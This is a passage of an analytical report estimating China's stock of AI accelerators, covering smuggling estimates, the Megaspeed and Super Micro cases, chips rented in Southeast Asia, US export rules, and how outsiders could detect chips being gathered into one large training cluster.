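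Those figures imply a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents and slightly more than a million for China. ChinaTalk's two counts gave China about 2.8 million. Epoch AI left out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It has separately estimated the smuggled chips at 660,000 H100-equivalents, but adding them closes less than half of the gap.

A million H100-equivalents under one owner would be enough for a training run several times the size of Grok 4's. But Epoch AI groups all mainland Chinese buyers together and has left the division among them for later work. Its estimate is therefore useful for comparing countries, but almost useless for judging how concentrated chip ownership is within China. Chip owners also may not be the ones using the chips, since companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from others.

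### What the buyers disclose

Alibaba and Tencent are publicly traded, so they report their capital spending, the money they put into buildings and equipment. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years.

To convert this spending into computing power, an analyst has to guess how much goes on chips and which chips the company can get. An H20 costs about $12,000 and counts as 0.15 H100-equivalents, so one H100-equivalent costs about $80,000 in H20s. It costs about $25,000 in H200s. If Alibaba spent half its money on chips, it could get 330,000 H100-equivalents with H20s or more than a million with H200s, depending mostly on what the US and Chinese governments allowed.

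Executives' remarks to investors can help explain changes in spending. In November 2025 Tencent reported that its quarterly capital spending had fallen by about a quarter from a year earlier. It told investors that its spending for the year would be lower than planned because of the limited supply of AI chips. Without that remark, an outsider might have concluded that Tencent was losing interest in AI. A company has reasons to blame its suppliers, but this explanation fits well with the end of H20 sales that year.

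A company that rents computing records the rent as an operating cost rather than capital spending, and lists a long lease among its future commitments. Disclosures about such leases can be specific. In August 2026, Nvidia disclosed that it would guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for OpenAI at a campus in Pike County, Ohio. The leases cover about 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment, enough for more than 3 million H100s, and the first of nine phases should open in Nvidia's 2029 financial year. The filing therefore identifies the site, the user and the power supply more than a year in advance. A similar disclosure about a Chinese developer would be much stronger evidence of concentration than any figure for capital spending.

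The evidence on Chinese leases is more obscure so far. Chinese financing filings reported by Bloomberg indicate that Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China (Grunewald, 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). The owner is a drone distributor that bought the servers from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings. If they are accurate, a search of AI companies' accounts would have missed these servers because a company in another industry owns them.

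### Unlisted firms and state bodies

ByteDance and DeepSeek are not publicly listed and, unlike Alibaba, do not publish quarterly accounts. This is a serious gap, because ByteDance is one of China's largest buyers of AI chips and DeepSeek is one of the companies most likely to attempt a very large training run. Outsiders have to rely on press reports and information from suppliers and lenders.

Lenders' records can be detailed enough to identify a particular machine, but only if its owner borrowed against it. Radar Digital's *Gigabyte traces Blackwell chips from China to Malaysia* reports that the rack securing the $14 million loan was a system with 72 Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's sources put the ordinary price of such a system at roughly $3 million to $4 million. The larger loan may reflect how scarce the chips are in China, or the borrower may have pledged other assets as well.

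State bodies publish some of their purchases as procurement notices. C4ADS searched Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million and enough to fill seven servers. The buyers had bundled the chips into much larger contracts, and C4ADS counted only the chips that the documents named. Most of the institutions had ties to the government and the defence industry, so the notices are useful evidence of who wants the chips. They are nearly useless for measuring how many the state owns, and a secret programme would be unlikely to publish such notices.

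### Megaspeed and the missing 50,000

Megaspeed, which rents computing to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, began as the overseas arm of a Chinese video-game developer. Associated Press' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026) reports that its total assets grew roughly 90-fold in a year, to almost $3 billion at the end of 2024. That figure comes from Singapore's company register, so public records can reveal rapid growth even at an unlisted firm if it is based in a country that keeps them open.

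Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Grunewald recounts that Nvidia inspected the company's sites in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the chips, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. If all of those were H100s in a single cluster, they could do about 1.7 × 10^26 operations in 100 days at 40% of peak speed, a third as many as Grok 4's training took.

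Accounts of the gap differ. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a shortfall in the number of chips Nvidia told American officials had been sold through its hardware partners. A mistake in sales records would be much less worrying than chips missing from a data centre.

Nvidia's account has changed. In mid-November 2025 it told Bloomberg that its checks had found everything where it should be. A month later it said it had visited more warehouses, which held the missing hardware, but gave no number. It has since said that it identified "substantially" all the chips, and Huang said it had "counted every one". Nvidia had told American officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them denied holding any of Megaspeed's equipment. Nvidia would not discuss the denials with Bloomberg.

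The warehouse explanation is plausible for at least part of the gap. Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025, and new arrivals might well have been in storage when the inspectors came. It is unclear how Megaspeed got these chips, because Nvidia says it stopped all sales to the company in June 2025, apart from parts and replacements that the US government allowed. The shipment was worth $787 million, or about $45,000 a chip, a normal price for a complete GB300. Server makers could have bought the chips from Nvidia before it stopped selling to Megaspeed, although Epoch AI dates the first GB300 shipments only to mid-2025.

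Megaspeed denies smuggling and told the Associated Press that it runs a "legitimate and lawful business". It has hired outside lawyers to investigate and announced an audit of all its restricted chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

No authority has found that Megaspeed diverted chips. The US Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and its officials inspected the company with Singaporean police in June 2025. On 23 November 2026, the department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not state that any took place. Singapore opened its own inquiry in February 2025, partly into possible false declarations about server purchases. It found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's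 former chief executive had committed a crime, but Liang's *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026) reports that investigations in both countries continue. As of 1 December, authorities had not established an export violation, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request*.

The discrepancy is therefore a good reason to look for the chips, but weaker evidence that they went to China. A list of serial numbers with each chip's location would settle most of the dispute, but neither company has published one. Even a perfect inventory would not show what the chips were used for, because Alibaba could train a model on a server in Malaysia without moving the server.

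### How soon each source helps

| Source | Example | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker's results | Nvidia, quarter to 25 October 2026 | 23 days |
| Chipmaker's full report | Nvidia, quarter to 26 July 2026 | One month |
| Ownership estimate | Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Three months |
| Procurement records | C4ADS, purchases to January 2026 | More than seven months |
| Trade records for one company | Megaspeed's GB300 imports, November 2025 | About a year until publication |

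Even the quickest of these disclosures covers a whole quarter, so a chip sold on the first day may not show up in the accounts for nearly four months. Still, quarterly results can provide a quick check on other estimates. On 11 November 2026 Grunewald estimated that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new licences. Six days later Nvidia disclosed its $2.4 billion of licensed sales, equivalent to about 96,000 chips. Both numbers could be right, since Nvidia counts Hong Kong as part of China and some of the chips may not have crossed to the mainland.

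Governments can get some of these records sooner than the public. American investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025 and inspected the company's premises the next month, while Bloomberg didn't publish its total for the imports until December. But Megaspeed had been importing chips since 2023, so even the government's inspection came about two years after the first deliveries.

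## How much computing power do the records miss?

Controlled chips smuggled into China and chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad hardly show up in customs records or company accounts. By ChinaTalk's count, they together provide slightly more than half of the computing power that Chinese companies can use. An analyst who adds up only lawful imports and domestic production could miss all of it. The Chinese government could physically gather only the smuggled chips, since the rented ones are abroad.

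### Starting from the known cases

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. It combined two separate calculations. The first begins with twelve cases in which prosecutors or journalists allege that chips were diverted or went missing.

| Alleged source | Chips | H100-equivalents |
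|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed's missing chips | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | About 28,000 | About 28,000 |

Two cases thus make up 90% of the alleged computing power. Epoch AI turns the allegations into a total in roughly this way:

smuggled total = alleged diversions × share that was real and reached China ÷ share of smuggling that has come to light

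None of these inputs is known precisely, so Epoch AI gives each one a range, repeatedly draws random values from those ranges, and reports the spread of the results.

### What the Super Micro case has proved

Half of the alleged total comes from one criminal case. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer, an American server maker. The prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers at the defendants' direction in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone (*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York).

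One defendant, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty on 8 October to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro. Its co-founder Wally Liaw denies the charges against him, as Constantin reported in *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). His trial has moved to March 2027, according to Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026). The third defendant was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case.

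Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but no trial has tested how many servers reached China. Epoch AI allows for anywhere from half to all of the $2.5 billion. If the true figure were only $510 million, the estimate would fall from 141,000 H100-equivalents to about 29,000. Those chips could still complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 100 days, and they would have moved in about three weeks. Prosecutors describe several brokers, with customers and delivery addresses in different parts of China, so one cluster probably did not receive all the chips.

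The case also weakens the evidence from inspections. Prosecutors say the defendants set out thousands of non-working replica servers for auditors after the real ones had gone. Counting servers in a warehouse is therefore poor evidence that the chips are still there unless the inspectors also switch the machines on.

### The assumed detection rate decides the answer

Epoch AI's central assumption is that about a quarter of smuggling has been detected. No direct evidence supports this number. Epoch AI based it partly on studies of other crimes, which put detection at 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It expects chip smugglers to be caught more often than some other smugglers because investigators who catch a repeat offender can usually trace the earlier shipments too. Its main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, but a note gives 10% to 60%.

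A simplified calculation shows how much the estimate depends on the detection rate. If three quarters of the Super Micro servers, half of Megaspeed's missing chips and all the chips in the smaller cases reached China, the total is 189,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also assumes that about 80% of what the reports allege is accurate, which lowers the total to 151,000. The table divides 151,000 by different detection rates.

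| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total | Of which undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million | 1.36 million |
| 25% | 610,000 | 450,000 |
| 50% | 300,000 | 150,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 | 40,000 |

Epoch AI's full simulation of this side gives a median of 530,000 and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing the detection rate alone reproduces almost that entire range, while leaving out Megaspeed would lower the 25% row only to about 430,000. The range is wide mostly because of disagreement about how often smugglers get caught, which new indictments will not settle.

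It may also be wrong to assume a single detection rate, since investigators probably find large schemes more easily than small ones. If they have found half of the large schemes and a tenth of the small ones, the total is about 480,000 chips, close to Epoch AI's median. But nearly half of those chips would have entered in small deals, compared with a tenth in the known cases, which makes the total much less alarming for someone worried about one large cluster.

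### Counting from the sellers' side

The second calculation is based on sales inside China, where selling the chips is legal and vendors advertise them. Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors by the chips each sells, then adds an allowance for buyers who import chips without going through a vendor. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Near the middle of those ranges, 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through vendors, which raises the total to about 146,000.

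The vendor numbers come largely from newspapers. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11. The Center for a New American Security's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) describes a similar search, which found 132 listings on three Chinese marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but the report calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. Most of the sellers journalists interviewed worked with several distributors, so two shops may well have been offering the same chips. Traders also have an obvious reason to exaggerate their stock.

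An error in the other direction matters more for a concentrated training effort. A state programme would have little reason to buy on a public marketplace, so its chips would be among the 18% that bypass the vendors. That share of Epoch AI's median total is about 120,000 H100-equivalents. The 18% is a guess, with a range of 4% to 43%, and every diversion case known to Epoch AI involved middlemen.

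The estimate from the sellers' side has a median of 700,000 and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI averaged simulated results from the two calculations, giving more weight to the diversion cases. The blended range, 290,000 to 1.6 million, is narrower than either original range. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat wider, because the two calculations share some evidence and their errors may therefore be related. Five of the twelve diversion cases also appear in the list of resale cases, and the $1 billion of chips that the Financial Times found on sale in 2025 may include some of the Super Micro servers.

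### Three estimates with common roots

Two earlier estimates look like independent support.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total through 2025, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 140,000 chips | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |

Much of the agreement among the three estimates comes from shared inputs. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and built its 2025 simulation on a similar one. Epoch AI took its 2024 vendor numbers and most of its sales per vendor from CNAS. CNAS relied on the same newspaper investigations that supply several of Epoch AI's cases, including one order for 2,400 H100s. If the reporters' sources exaggerated, all three estimates are too high.

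The two later estimates also depend on the Super Micro indictment, which pushed both of them up. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 was 240,000 until news of the case broke, and its author then raised it by 30%, a reasonable response to new evidence.

The estimates differ mostly because they assume different mixes of smuggled chips. Epoch AI's 2025 figure is 30% higher than ChinaTalk's in number of chips. The gap widens to 54% in computing power because Epoch AI thinks about half the chips were from the newer Blackwell family. For 2024, ChinaTalk counted every smuggled chip as an H100, while Epoch AI calculates that CNAS's mix of chips amounted to only about 103,000 H100-equivalents because many were older A100s.

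Evidence that uses none of these cases would be better support. The gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade records is one example, though it covers only one route. If the missing servers held the same mix of chips as the Super Micro servers, the gap would be about 180,000 H100-equivalents, or 27% of Epoch AI's median estimate.

### Chips that never enter China

When a Chinese company rents a server in Malaysia, the customs record shows only a shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia, because only data crosses the Chinese border. Company accounts rarely show who rents the server either.

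American export law did not fill the gap. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that its export rules did not cover providing computing power over a network. Cloud companies therefore needed no licence to rent out chips that they could not have shipped to the customer. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reports that a US agency was still working out in August 2026 how Chinese firms rented Nvidia chips abroad. The four big American cloud providers would not tell ChinaTalk what share of their computing power served Chinese companies.

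ChinaTalk's own estimate is 1,026,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. ChinaTalk added up known projects, mainly in Southeast Asia, and multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered ones. The largest uncertainty is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a blog post, puts the figure between 670,000 and about 9 million. It starts from the 16 million H100-equivalents that American cloud providers hold and allows for what American AI developers rent, so its upper figure is better read as an upper limit on what is available than as an estimate of what China uses.

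Other evidence shows that the business is large, but not how many chips it involves. *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026) cites a New York Times finding that companies with Chinese customers or part-Chinese ownership built at least 29 of 85 large data centres in four Southeast Asian countries. DayOne, a data-centre company in the region, got 69% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from a single customer. Reuters presumed the customer was ByteDance, according to the South Korean journalist 황 (2026) in *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상*.

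The number of chips one company can use matters more than the regional total. If one company rented a quarter of ChinaTalk's million chips, it could do nearly 9 × 10^26 operations in 100 days at 40% of peak, well above the estimate for Grok 4. The chips would probably be at several sites, which would make it harder to use them all in one training run.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers could use chips rented abroad for large training runs, because of the delay in connections to China. One of its readers objected, persuasively, that this delay hardly matters, because during training the chips mostly exchange data with each other inside the data centre. The developer only has to send in the training data and collect the finished model. Asia Times recounts a Wall Street Journal report of four engineers who carried the data from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur on hard drives and rented about 300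 servers there. If each server had eight H100s, together they could do about 8 × 10^24 operations in 100 days, two fifths of the estimate for GPT-4. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were also training models in Southeast Asia.

Chips rented abroad would be a poor basis for a secret national effort. The host country could cut the power or inspect the building, and Washington could stop the supply of new chips and parts. These chips are best counted toward the computing power Chinese companies can use for training in normal times, but not toward what Beijing could gather in a crisis.

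### What the November 2026 rule could reveal

The rule that BIS put into force on 19 November 2026 should make some of this renting visible, at least to the US government. The licence requirement described earlier applies above the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster describes several further requirements:

- Data centres that already provide that much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions".
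- The control also applies when an owner starts using existing chips to serve Chinese companies above the threshold.
- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer or its parent company has its headquarters in the United States. They must report the exempt sales.

Overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies must also identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The economist Garcia Herrero, in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026), says the threshold is so low that it covers almost any AI data centre. So in principle, every rental large enough for a competitive training run should produce a licence application.

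Outsiders may see little of this, because BIS does not normally publish applications. Some operators may not apply, and the rule cannot cover Huawei chips that a Chinese company installs abroad without American technology. But even the number of applications filed before the February deadline would be better evidence than anything published so far.

The rule has also changed the activity it would measure. Chinese cloud companies and AI developers tried to secure foreign computing power before the rule arrived, buying rentals early instead of chips, according to a Reuters report that 황 cites. Nvidia had already asked foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, according to Udinmwen's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (2026). After the rule took effect, Nvidia told its Southeast Asian partners that it was temporarily suspending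 shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*.

Rental prices for Nvidia's B300 chips then fell, and Asian data centres sought American customers (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*). This fits the view that Chinese companies had rented a large share of the region's best chips. An early-2026 estimate of rented computing power may already be too high.

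### A total for China

ChinaTalk's supply-side count adds the two gaps to the better-documented sources.

| Source | Median, H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

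ChinaTalk gives its range for the total as a 90% confidence range, but the low and high ends are almost exactly the sums of the four sources' low and high ends. The four sources are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. If their errors are independent, a 90% range would be narrower, closer to 2.2 million to 4 million.

Only about 1.8 million of these H100-equivalents are inside China. Using Epoch AI's higher smuggling estimate raises that to 2 million, a third of them smuggled. The true stock in the country would then be nearly 50% larger than the records of lawful imports and domestic production show.

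One official figure to compare with this comes from a speech on a Chinese government website, which a ChinaTalk reader pointed out. It put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is 10^15 operations a second. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit operations, which is reasonably close to ChinaTalk's count, but only 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit operations. Officials may also have left out smuggled chips or included machines that no longer work, so the figure is only a weak check.

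### Could the missing chips all sit in one place?

Another way to estimate the maximum size of a hidden cluster is to subtract every chip with a known owner from the world's supply. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, did this with Epoch AI's ownership data. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole, and about 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expected that further work could trace much of this, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They refer to chips, but their total of 20.2 million matches Epoch AI's figure in H100-equivalents, so the million is probably in H100-equivalents too.

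The table shows what it would mean to put different quantities in one place, at their rate of 10 megawatts for every 10,000 H100-equivalents.

| Quantity in one cluster | H100-equivalents | Power, megawatts | Operations in 100 days at 40% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything unaccounted for | 1 million | 1,000 | 3.4 × 10^27 |
| Epoch AI's median for smuggling | 660,000 | 660 | 2.3 × 10^27 |
| All the alleged Super Micro servers | 141,000 | 141 | 4.8 × 10^26 |
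| A cluster that is difficult to conceal | 100,000 | 100 | 3.4 × 10^26 |
| The smallest that satellites reliably reveal | 10,000 | 10 | 3.4 × 10^25 |

A cluster of a million would be alarming, with more than three times the computing power that outsiders guess was used for the largest runs of 2026, but it is very implausible. It would need about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces, or somewhat less if the chips were Blackwells, which do more work per watt. It would also be a hundred times the size at which satellite images normally reveal a data centre.

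It would also be very hard for one buyer to collect the chips. If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, smuggled chips would account for most of the missing million, and many of them reached China through dozens of competing traders. One vendor described typical orders of 200 or 300 chips. At 250 chips an order, Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips would take nearly 1,900 orders. A single buyer would have had to be behind almost all of those orders over two years without any trader or journalist noticing.

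Some of the million chips may not exist, because that figure is the difference between two large estimates. A 5% error in the total of 20.2 million would change it by about a million, and Epoch AI's estimates for individual families of Nvidia chips have been off by more than 5%. The figure would also include chips in transit, in warehouses, and at thousands of small companies and universities.

A hidden cluster of around 100,000 H100-equivalents is much harder to dismiss. One or two schemes as large as the alleged Super Micro diversion could supply it. Koopmanschap and Barten think concealing a site that size would be difficult but cannot be ruled out. Even if its owner got only 15% of peak performance from unsupported chips, the cluster could do more operations in 100 days than most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed for training.

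A secret cluster could also use chips that are already counted. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million H100-equivalents to China, but no published figures show how many each owner has. If the Chinese government ordered several companies to hand over 100,000 of them, the world total and every estimate of smuggling would stay the same.

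## How could an outsider tell that scattered chips are being gathered?

To notice a government gathering chips already in the country, an outsider would have to detect a change in who controls them, where they are or how they are connected. News reports tend to call any large number of chips with something in common a "cluster", but chips can share an owner or a building without being able to work together on one training run.

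### Ownership, location and networking

A company can control a lot of computing power without having much of it in one place. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, estimated that China has more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity and that the largest internet company leases a fifth of it. The company therefore controls nearly 5 gigawatts, but this total doesn't show how many sites the capacity is spread across, and ordinary computers presumably use much of the power.

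One site can also serve several companies. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists Anthropic, the software company Cursor and SpaceX's own AI business as users of SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, the largest in the world. SpaceX's stock-market filing describes the first two clusters there as separate, each with about 110,000 processors. An analyst who treated the whole site as one machine working for one developer would greatly overstate what any of its users could train.

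The chips' owner, host and user may be different companies. InternetUA's *Чипи Nvidia на $13,3 млрд для клієнтів із Китаю* (2026) relays a Reuters report on internal contract approvals at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing to Chinese customers. One approval records a $1.52 billion order from an Alibaba subsidiary for 440 Blackwell systems. At about $3.5 million each, these are probably racks of 72 chips, so the order would amount to about 79,000 H100-equivalents. The subsidiary was renting capacity, not buying the machines. Other approvals cover projects in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. The documents do not show who would end up using the chips.

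| What changes | Traces it may leave | Ordinary reasons for it |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Sales between firms, leases, loan filings | Mergers, bankruptcies, large cloud contracts |
| Location | Tenders for power and cooling, servers leaving other sites | Cheaper land and electricity |
| Network | Orders for switches and optical links | A cloud company wants to rent out large blocks of chips |

A change of ownership is the easiest sign to avoid, because a government could instead order several cloud companies to reserve their chips for one developer. Outsiders might then notice other customers losing access or paying more, but an ordinary chip shortage has the same effect. Resales of servers are also ambiguous. One buyer taking the machines from dozens of failing data centres would suggest gathering, but the buyer might be a dealer who sells them on in small lots.

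Around 80 lorries could carry 100,000 H100s. At eight chips to a server, the chips would fill 12,500 servers, which weigh about 1,600 tonnes if each is as heavy as Nvidia's own. The building that receives them would be much easier to notice than the lorries. If the servers drew power at the same rate as the Amazon cluster described earlier, they would use more than 125 megawatts, and the cooling system would have to remove nearly all of that as heat.

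### How much networking 100,000 chips need

Chips in different servers communicate through switches, devices that pass data between the cables plugged into them. Suppose each switch has 128 ports and each chip needs one cable. A single switch can then connect 128 chips. To connect more, engineers add layers, with each bottom switch using 64 ports for chips and 64 for cables to the layer above. Two layers can join up to 8,192 chips and three can join up to about 524,000. If every layer carries the full traffic, the requirements are

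switches = (2 × layers − 1) × chips ÷ 128

optical modules between switches = 2 × (layers − 1) × chips

An optical module converts electrical signals to light and back, so a long cable needs one at each end. The table applies the formulas to 100,000 chips. It leaves out both the connections inside servers and the ordinary network that links every data centre to storage and the internet.

| Arrangement | Switches | Optical modules between switches | Modules per chip |
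|---|---|---|---|
| 12,500 separate servers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Groups of 128 chips | 780 | 0 | 0 |
| About a dozen clusters of 8,192 | 2,300 | 200,000 | 2 |
| One cluster | 3,900 | 400,000 | 4 |

The number of modules per chip is a better sign that chips are being gathered than the total number, which rises whenever a country buys more chips. A buyer that plans to run thousands of small models has little reason to pay for four modules per chip.

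Joining a dozen medium clusters into one large cluster takes about 1,600 more switches and 200,000 more optical modules, but no new chips. If a site that already had its accelerators suddenly ordered that equipment, the order would be one of the best available signs of a coming large run. However, a builder can save money by giving the top layer of the network less capacity. At a quarter of full capacity, joining the clusters would take only about 50,000 more modules, which a large cloud company might buy routinely.

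Huawei's products make purchases of networking equipment harder to interpret, because the company sells chips and networking together. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD joins over 8,000 Ascend chips, according to Digital Watch's *Huawei unveils roadmap for next-generation AI super pods*. Each pod has 128 cabinets for computing and 32 for communications, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* (2025). A buyer of 100,000 chips in these pods would get nearly 400 communications cabinets, even if it wanted the chips only for inference. Huawei's pods are also growing, and Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, describes systems that join 15,488 chips with optical networking.

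For Huawei's customers, then, the better indicator is the equipment that connects pods to each other. Huawei's SuperCluster design joins 64 pods, or about half a million chips. A buyer that orders a dozen pods and the links between them is at least preparing for the possibility of one large job. Outsiders have made little use of this evidence because press reviews of Chinese procurement have mostly covered chip counts and spending.

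### Planned, contracted and installed chips

Procurement documents describe chips at three stages. Planned chips appear in an investment approval or a tender, which invites suppliers to bid. Contracted chips have a supplier and an agreed price but may never arrive. Installed chips are in a data hall and connected to power. Adding the three together can produce an alarming total even when very little computing power is installed.

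Bloomberg's *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips*, an investigation from July 2025, is mainly about planned chips. Its reporters examined investment approvals, tenders and company filings for some three dozen data centres in China's western deserts. Most of the chips were to go to a single compound in Xinjiang. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* puts the compound's share at about 70% of the computing power. That would be about 80,000 chips. If they were all H100s or H200s on one network, running at 40% of peak speed, they could do about 2.7 × 10^26 operations in 100 days, more than half as many as Grok 4's training took.

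Local governments in Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai approved 39 projects in the last quarter of 2024, and by June 2025 at least seven were under construction or had secured tenders for AI computing services. The documents didn't explain how the companies would get chips they could not legally buy. Bloomberg found no evidence that China had amassed, or could amass, 115,000 banned chips, or that smaller numbers had gone to central sites.

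People familiar with the American investigations told the reporters that they knew of no smuggling network able to deliver more than 100,000 chips to one place. US officials thought only about 25,000 restricted chips had reached China. Given later estimates of smuggling and the allegations in the Super Micro case, there now seems to be much less reason to doubt that so many chips could reach China. There is more reason to doubt that they would all go to one place, because the smugglers in the known cases served many buyers.

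Most of the named purchases are small. LexisNexis' *How Chinese entities are already using Nvidia’s powerful H200 AI chips*, a repost of a Reuters review from December 2025, draws on more than 100 tenders and academic papers. A state-run institute in Hefei and an air force medical university each sought eight H200s, while a company owned by Binhai county, in eastern China, wanted 384. The largest plan was for a hub in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, with more than 8,000 H200s, 12,000 gaming cards and 4,500 Huawei Ascend 910C servers.

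The chips in the Urumqi plan would have one owner and one site but would still make a poor training cluster. A developer would probably use the H200s alone for a large run, because mixing chip types is inefficient. The plan also gives the hub's total capacity as 20,000 petaflops, but the Huawei servers alone would exceed that if each held eight chips. Perhaps they hold fewer, or nobody had designed the hub in detail.

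In November 2026, Reuters published a larger review, which AsiaOne carried as *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026). It covers more than 150 procurement notices, investment plans, construction contracts and company disclosures. The projects and equipment agreements in it involve restricted H100, H200 and H800 chips and have a combined reported value of more than 23 billion yuan (about $3.2 billion). They belong to local government ventures, universities and regional computing centres as well as large technology firms.

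The $3.2 billion (23 billion yuan) combines planned investments, signed contracts and finished installations, and it includes buildings and power systems. One project from the earlier review allows a rough conversion into chips. A company in Hubei province planned to deploy 128 H200 servers for the telecoms company China Unicom for 307 million yuan, or 2.4 million yuan a server. At that rate, 23 billion yuan would buy about 77,000 chips. At the 6 million yuan that sellers were asking for a server in October 2026, it would buy only about 31,000, with nothing left for buildings.

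Even the higher number of chips, gathered into one cluster and running at 40% of peak, could perform in 100 days only about half the operations used to train Grok 4. The projects are spread from the coast to the remote west, so the documents are evidence of widespread demand for Nvidia chips, not of chips being gathered in one place. Some of these documents may also be in the earlier Reuters review, so adding the two together could count them twice.

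Some of the planned chips probably don't exist. A facility in Gansu province was expected to install thousands of Nvidia chips before the end of the year, but AsiaOne reports that it is still unclear whether they arrived. Local developers have reason to name impressive chips when seeking investment, and several bidders for one contract may each list the same chips. A completed purchase is better evidence than a plan. Procurement records show that a university with close military ties bought H200s in October, according to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). Such a record shows who bought which type of chip, but laboratory purchases are usually far too small to matter for a frontier training run.

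### Can China pool its idle chips?

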